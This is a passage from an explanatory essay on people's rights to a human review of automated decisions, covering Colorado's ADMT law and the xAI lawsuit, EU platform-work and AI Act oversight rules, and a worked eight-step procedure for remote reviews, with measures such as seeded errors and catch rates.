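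People who do have the right may find that nobody can enforce it for a while. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. A court order bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law that replaced it until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to block the new law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to make that request, but it may decide not to, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

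The order also covers violations that occur during the wait, according to *State Requirements And Federal Challenges*. If xAI goes ahead and the court hasn't ruled by January, a company could apparently refuse every review that month, and the attorney general couldn't act on it later. Consumers can't sue under the law. After the wait and until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

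### App workers and the AI Act in the EU

Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, which would rule out the temporary automated blocks of Uber drivers that led to the Dutch fine. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and the reasons. A dissatisfied worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

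A driver accused of taking a long route for a higher fare could therefore tell the contact person about a closed road. But the directive doesn't guarantee that the explanation reaches whoever carries out the review. The conference call in Jackie Martin's Medicare case had the same weakness. A platform could avoid this problem by making the contact person the reviewer, but a combative first conversation might then bias the review.

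A directive binds governments, which have to turn it into national law. In a country that missed the December deadline, a driver generally can't directly enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law in the meantime.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override the output and stop the system. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

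Article 14 gives the person affected no right to a review or a conversation. The article could still help a reviewer, because a system that shows its limits is easier to question. Its requirement on automation bias looks weak, since even training doesn't remove the bias. Article 14 doesn't specify how many people should check an output, except for the two-person rule for face matches.

### The case against strict duties

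Businesses object mainly to the number of cases they would have to review. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado that every notice of a decision comes with a right to request a review. It argued that if the same rules applied to routine matters as to hiring and firing, companies would use up staff time on trivial cases and neglect the people with serious ones.

This argument applies better to notices than to reviews, since only people who ask get a review. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and 11.5% of those applicants ask for a review, the rate at which Medicare Advantage members appealed denials in 2024, half-hour reviews would take 5,750 hours a year, or three to four full-time employees. A lender of that size can afford this, but the number of requests could rise quickly. BCLP reports that job seekers increasingly use AI to apply for a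 wider range of jobs, and they could use the same tools to request a review of every rejection. If every refused loan applicant asked for a review, the lender would need about 30 reviewers, and the honest objections would be harder to find.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the total cost in Colorado. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that the Department of Law had published no analysis of what its rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to prepare or, failing that, staged deadlines with the most important duties, such as human review, first.

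Delay can hurt people too. Colorado companies have 30 days to tell somebody about an adverse decision, and the October draft would give them another 45 days to complete a review. Together these can take up to two and a half months, by which time a landlord has probably let the flat to somebody else. The August draft required companies to put the decision on hold during a review where possible. Pausing a decision about a benefit or a bank account costs the company fairly little, but a landlord who holds a flat empty loses rent and keeps out another tenant.

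Requiring review can also add errors. The mediocre reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected 30% of wrong decisions and wrongly changed 5% of right ones, did more good than harm only when more than about one decision in seven was wrong. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case, so the share of wrong decisions among those reviewed on request will often be high enough, but it may not be if software files most of the requests.

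### The case for strict duties

Without a strict duty, an organisation that makes a mistake often leaves somebody else to sort it out, as HMRC did with the families it asked for paperwork. A company that must review every serious complaint properly has a reason to make fewer wrong decisions. Strict duties also make it harder to pretend that a person is deciding. Most of the employers in the ICO's inquiry sincerely thought their managers were making the decisions, and presumably only an outside check would have corrected them.

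Some useful duties would require little extra work. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If the notice said that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could check the file or question the requirement. The employer's software already has both numbers. According to Mondaq, the October draft nevertheless dropped an express requirement to give the principal reasons for a decision. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have also asked Colorado for stronger rules.

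Specific reasons would probably also reduce the cost of reviews, because people who can see that the file is right may not object, and people who can see a mistake will send the one document that matters. So it seems sensible to be strict about reasons, records and the reviewer's authority in every case, but to let reviewers spend less time on a case about a shop card than on one about a home.

Colorado's factors allow that flexibility, but they include cost and don't specify a format. A file-only review is usually cheapest, so companies will tend to choose it. That should be good enough for the tenant with a letter clearing them of a violation. Another tenant might have a neighbour's made-up noise complaint on file and no letter to disprove it. Under the August draft, this tenant could describe the quarrel when asking for the review, but the landlord would decide whether anybody rang to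 ask about it.

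## How to run a remote review of a disputed AI decision

None of the four laws sets out a complete review procedure, so an organisation has to assemble one from other sources. Much of it can come from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Virtual Hearings in Agency Adjudication* (2021) covers hearings that people join on their own devices from a place they choose. A 2023 ACUS recommendation covers decisions made without a formal hearing, which is what most people who contest an automated decision get. The EDPS adds advice on how people should work with software, though mainly for those who check decisions before they take effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a measurable sign for each condition of effective review. The paper is about software security and reports no new experiment, but most of the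 conditions apply just as well to a benefits office.

Together these sources support an eight-step procedure, but only one step has direct experimental evidence that it helps reviewers resist a machine's mistakes.

| Step | Published source | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with specific reasons | ACUS, 2023 | Reasoned judgment |
| Choice of format | ACUS, 2021 | Evidence on how fair a hearing feels, little on accuracy |
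| Shared record | ACUS, 2023, in part | Mostly judgment, though reviewers of debt cases did better when software pointed them to the right documents |
| First judgment before seeing the software's answer | EDPS and Ghanem | Experiments, mostly on other kinds of decision |
| Interpreter, disability needs, private contact with an adviser | ACUS, 2021 | Observation of courts that lacked them |
| Conversation | ACUS, 2023, in part | Reasoned judgment |
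| Written reasons | ACUS, 2023 | Reasoned judgment |
| Second reviewer | ACUS, 2023, and EDPS | Judgment, and some arithmetic |

### The notice and the choice of format

Suppose Carla is raising a daughter and receives £640 a month from the agency, a benefit only for parents who don't live with a partner. Software finds a car insurance policy, a bank account and a phone contract that link Tom, the girl's father, to Carla's address. An official proposes to stop the payments for suspected fraud and reclaim the past year's £7,680.

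In 2023, ACUS recommended that agencies send the reasons for a proposed decision in enough detail, and early enough, for the person to contest it. The notice should also explain how to send evidence, how much time there is and how to see the case file. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts and process behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the rule or principle that makes it acceptable. Carla needs both. If the letter names the three records, she can answer that they are out of date. If it also quotes the rule about partners, she can argue that a father who comes round three evenings a week to put his daughter to bed doesn't live there.

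The agency can tell Carla which records count against her without disclosing how the software picked her case out of thousands. Fraud teams often worry that specific reasons will help people cheat, but these records reveal little about the selection method. The agency should also keep paying her during the review unless the evidence is already strong. It can reclaim the £640 later, but if it stops paying her and she misses her rent, repaying her later won't undo that.

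The notice should also offer a choice of format. The *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024), a staff draft that the ACUS Assembly didn't adopt, would have notices list the options for written, in-person, video and telephone hearings. The 2021 recommendation calls for agencies to publish how people can ask to take part remotely and how they can object. Neither gives anyone a right to a meeting, and ACUS's *Best Practices for Using Video Teleconferencing for Hearings* (2014) expressly takes no position on when someone should get one.

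Letting people ask for an in-person meeting without giving a reason is a judgment call. Claimants often know better than the agency whether a call will do, and people in Utah whom the court randomly assigned to video were less likely to feel fairly treated. A tick box on the form should be enough. Staff should phone people who don't return the form, since a quarter of Social Security claimants never answered a similar question. For example, Carla works shifts and ticks "telephone". The form tells her that she can change her mind after reading the file, when she will know better what the dispute is about.

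### The record and the reviewer's first answer

Carla and the reviewer should work from the same record, which should include the data that went into the software, the result and the software version that produced it. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) recommends that agencies record who worked on a case, its history, the issues and how the agency resolved them. It doesn't mention software versions, so including them is a judgment call.

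The version matters because agencies change their software. Suppose the version that flagged Carla counted any record at her address, however old, and a June update ignores records more than two years old. A reviewer who runs her case through the new version will see no flag and may conclude that the original flag was a glitch. If the old version is on record, the reviewer can see that the agency has probably flagged other separated parents for the same reason.

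Carla sees that the insurance policy dates from 2021, when Tom still lived with her. The agency may be able to check his present address in tax or driving licence records without asking her for anything. HMRC's payroll check worked in much the same way. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Adopts Four New Recommendations at 84th Plenary Session*, ACUS adopted a recommendation early in 2026 on obtaining government records for such cases, including those in which the decision-maker has to get them.

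The reviewer then reads the records and Carla's reply without seeing the software's score or reasons. The question on the screen should be specific, such as "Do these records show that Tom lives at this address now?" The reviewer writes, "Not by themselves. The insurance record is old. I need his current address." After the reviewer answers, the screen shows that the software scored the case 87 out of 100 and gave weight to the phone contract, which the reviewer had overlooked. The reviewer doesn't change the answer but now has another question for Carla, so the software's output can still be useful when the reviewer sees it second.

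The EDPS describes the same order of work in radiology, where some clinicians record their own reading before seeing the software's. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgment first. Both suggest that the step helps, but a reviewer of a contested decision already knows the outcome, which the experiments usually hid.

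An agency can also check whether reviewers take this step seriously. Ghanem suggests counting how many cases have a recorded first answer and how often that answer differs from the software's. If the two never differ, or if reviewers always save the first answer a few seconds before the final one, they are probably entering the first answer after they have settled on the final one.

### The conversation

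Many disputes don't need a conversation. If Carla's only problem were a missing lease, the reviewer could ask for it by email. According to ACUS's 2023 recommendation, people should be able to rebut adverse information when their credibility is at issue, but the agency can decide whether they do so in writing or orally. Talking to Carla seems better, because the reviewer can ask about whatever her answer leaves unclear. The caller should be the person who decides the case, unlike the naviHealth employee who spoke to Jackie Martin's son.

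Carla speaks Portuguese and isn't confident in English, so the agency books 90 minutes for a half-hour call with an interpreter. Translating each sentence in turn made immigration court hearings two or three times as long. Another claimant might need captions because of hearing loss, or written questions in advance because of anxiety. According to ACUS's 2021 recommendation, video can help people whose disabilities make travel hard but shut out people who can't manage the equipment, which is another reason to let claimants choose whether to use it.

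ACUS also wants agencies to explain how people can consult their advisers privately during a remote hearing, which defendants in Cook County's television hearings couldn't do. On a telephone call, the reviewer can pause while the adviser rings Carla on another line. The 2023 recommendation would let a friend or relative help someone who has no representative. But a silent helper can be a problem, and the 2021 recommendation suggests participants disclose anybody off camera. Carla may not talk freely about Tom if he is sitting next to her, so the reviewer should ask at the start whether she is alone and offer another time if she isn't.

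Other arrangements address complaints from litigants in Utah. The agency can agree in advance on a signal for wanting to speak and on when to stop the call because of a bad connection. ACUS recommends that support staff handle technical problems so the reviewer can concentrate on the case. It also advises people to wait a few seconds after others finish speaking, because of audio delays.

The reviewer asks Carla about each record in turn. She says that Tom moved out in 2023 and never told his bank, that they kept the phone contract because a family plan is cheaper, and that he rents a room across town. She thinks he will send his lease, and he does, along with proof of a year of rent payments. The call helped mainly by giving the reviewer something to check. The reviewer didn't have to decide whether Carla sounded honest, which is hard to judge by phone. If Tom had refused to help, as former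 partners sometimes do, the reviewer would have had only three old records and Carla's word.

### Written reasons and a second reviewer

ACUS recommended in 2023 that reasons be in plain language, include the factual basis, and give more detail when the stakes are higher. Carla's decision should state that Tom has rented a room elsewhere since 2023, that his bank and insurer hold an old address, that a shared phone contract doesn't show that two people live together, and that her payments will continue. If the reviewer had found against her, the decision should have explained why the reviewer didn't accept her account.

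Reviewers should have to explain their decisions in equal detail whether they agree or disagree with the software, so that agreeing isn't quicker. Their explanations should also go to the people who maintain the software, who can then fix errors such as counting old insurance policies.

An accusation of fraud can lead to a debt, a prosecution or the loss of a home, so it should have a second reviewer. ACUS recommends review by another official unless caseload, staffing, time or low stakes make it impracticable. When the possible sanctions are serious, it also suggests separating investigators from decision-makers.

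The EDPS describes two ways to arrange a second review. In a sequential review, the second person checks the first one's decision. In a parallel review, each decides without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review takes more work because both people must do a full review, but it avoids passing on the first reviewer's mistake. In Carla's case, the second reviewer reads the file and listens to the recorded call. The reviewer is less sure than the first about the three evenings a week, but agrees that the lease settles where Tom lives.

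Suppose the agency stops a payment only if both reviewers independently find fraud, and each reviewer alone misses 60% of wrong accusations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If the second reviewer misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, perhaps because both trust bank records too much, both will miss 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The second reviewer still helps, but only half as much. Requiring both to agree also lets more real fraud through. If each reviewer wrongly clears 5% of real frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will clear nearly 10%, because either can stop the accusation.

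### Signs that the review works

An agency could follow all eight steps on paper and still review badly. Ghanem's signs give it something to measure:

| Condition | What to measure | What might worry Carla's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors a reviewer catches without the software | Reviewers miss an out-of-date address |
| Time | Median time per review against the time available, and the length of the queue | The queue grows while reviews get shorter |
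| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Nobody saved the software version |
| Judgment first | Share of cases with a recorded first answer, and how often it differs from the software's | The two always match |
| Vigilance | Catch rate over time, and changes to decisions against the software's measured error rate | The catch rate falls every month |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | Reviewers report to the manager who bought the software |
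| Power to stop the system | Time it takes in a drill | Stopping the faulty flags takes six weeks |

The fifth row depends on knowing how often the software is wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That rate would be reasonable if the system were wrong in 5% of cases, but worrying if it were wrong in 20%.

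To compare the reversal rate with the error rate, the agency can give a random sample of contested decisions to a separate team that has time to investigate them properly. In its recommendation on quality assurance, ACUS says checkers should have no reason to fear the people whose work they check. Suppose the team examines 200 contested decisions and finds that 60 of the original decisions (30%) were wrong. The reviewers had reversed only 31 (15.5%), correcting 24 of the 60 errors and wrongly changing 7 of the 140 correct decisions.

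If they had instead caught 30 errors and wrongly changed 30 correct decisions, the two rates would have matched, so the agency also has to look at individual cases.

Ghanem holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, whatever the official procedure. That is true over a long period but too harsh over a short one. If 10% of decisions are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has about a 4% chance of making no corrections in 30 cases, and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors has a 29% chance.

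### Time per case

Suppose a proper review takes 90 minutes, with half an hour each for reading the file, holding the call and writing the decision. A reviewer with six hours a day for casework can complete four reviews, so 12 reviewers can complete 48. If 60 requests arrive each day, the queue grows by 12 a day, or 240 in four working weeks. To keep up, reviewers would have to cut the average review to 72 minutes, and the call is the easiest part to cut.

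Tracking the queue and the median time together lets the agency notice this before reviewers start skipping steps. Turning the median into a target would be a mistake. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them.

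The study of debt cases showed that a falling median isn't always bad, so the agency should read it alongside the number of errors that reviewers catch.

### Seeded errors

Security staff who watch X-ray screens already work with seeded errors. The EDPS explains that a system called Threat Image Projection shows them realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells them whether they spotted each one. This is meant to keep staff alert when real threats are rare and to measure their performance.

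A benefits agency could test reviewers by planting closed cases whose correct outcome it has since learned, or by copying a real file and attaching a bank record from someone else with the same name. It must ensure that no planted decision reaches a real claimant. Reviewers should know that the agency plants cases but not which ones they are. The queue also needs planted cases in which the software was right, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every error by reversing every decision.

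Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 40%. With only 50 cases, chance can shift this rate considerably. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 26% to 54%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives about 28% to 54%. With 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

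The agency can conclude that this reviewer misses many errors, but not that a colleague who caught 26 of 50 is better, since the true difference could be anything from 7 percentage points in the first reviewer's favour to 31 in the colleague's. The results are therefore more useful for feedback and training than for ranking staff. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards, and seeded errors would supply many examples of such failures.

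Reviewers cannot phone the claimant in a planted file, which is a weakness of the method. Carla's reviewer learned about the rented room from the call, and a planted file would test only the reviewer's work before that point. An agency could pay people to play claimants, but this would be expensive and reviewers might recognise them.

The other weakness is that planted errors may differ from the ones the software makes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of planted errors they miss. If the reviewer missed 30 of the 50 planted errors (60%) and the checking team finds that they also missed 40 of 50 real ones (80%), the ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3.

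A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewer catches the software's errors as well as anybody else's. A higher ratio suggests the reviewer tends to be wrong on the same cases as the software. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's answer first, but nobody has tested this in the paper or, apparently, since. With samples this small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7, so the agency would need several hundred cases before relying much on it.

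### Rehearing a sample in person

Seeded errors can't show whether a reviewer would have decided differently after meeting the claimant in person. ACUS recommended in 2014 that agencies periodically check whether video hearings produce outcomes comparable to those of in-person hearings, and warned in 2021 that such comparisons are difficult. Comparing average outcomes is particularly unreliable when claimants choose their own hearing format. An agency can avoid that problem by taking a random sample of finished remote reviews and having a different reviewer, who doesn't know the first result, hear the same claimants in person.

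Two reviewers often disagree even when they work in the same way, so half the sample should get a second remote review instead of an in-person one, to show how much disagreement is normal. Suppose the agency rehears 200 cases in person and 200 remotely, and the second reviewer reaches a different result in 24 of the in-person cases (12%) and 14 of the remote ones (7%). The 95% interval for this five-point gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the gap could be chance. With 500 cases each way and the same percentages, the interval would be about 1 to 9.

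A thousand rehearings is a lot for one agency, so it could spread them over several years or draw more of the sample from cases that depended on whether someone was telling the truth, where a meeting seems most likely to matter. ACUS notes that a sample weighted this way can miss problems in other cases. The agency would also need later evidence, such as tax or tenancy records, to tell which of two conflicting results was right.

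Claimants who have already won have nothing to gain from a second hearing, so the agency should pay their fares and promise that the rehearing can't leave them worse off. If half still refuse, the results apply only to the people who were willing to come.

The EDPS points out that sampling checks decisions after they are made, when the harm has often already happened, and that people outside the sample may get no correction. If the checks show that outdated addresses repeatedly lead to fraud accusations against separated parents, the agency has to search its records for other parents affected, including those who never objected.
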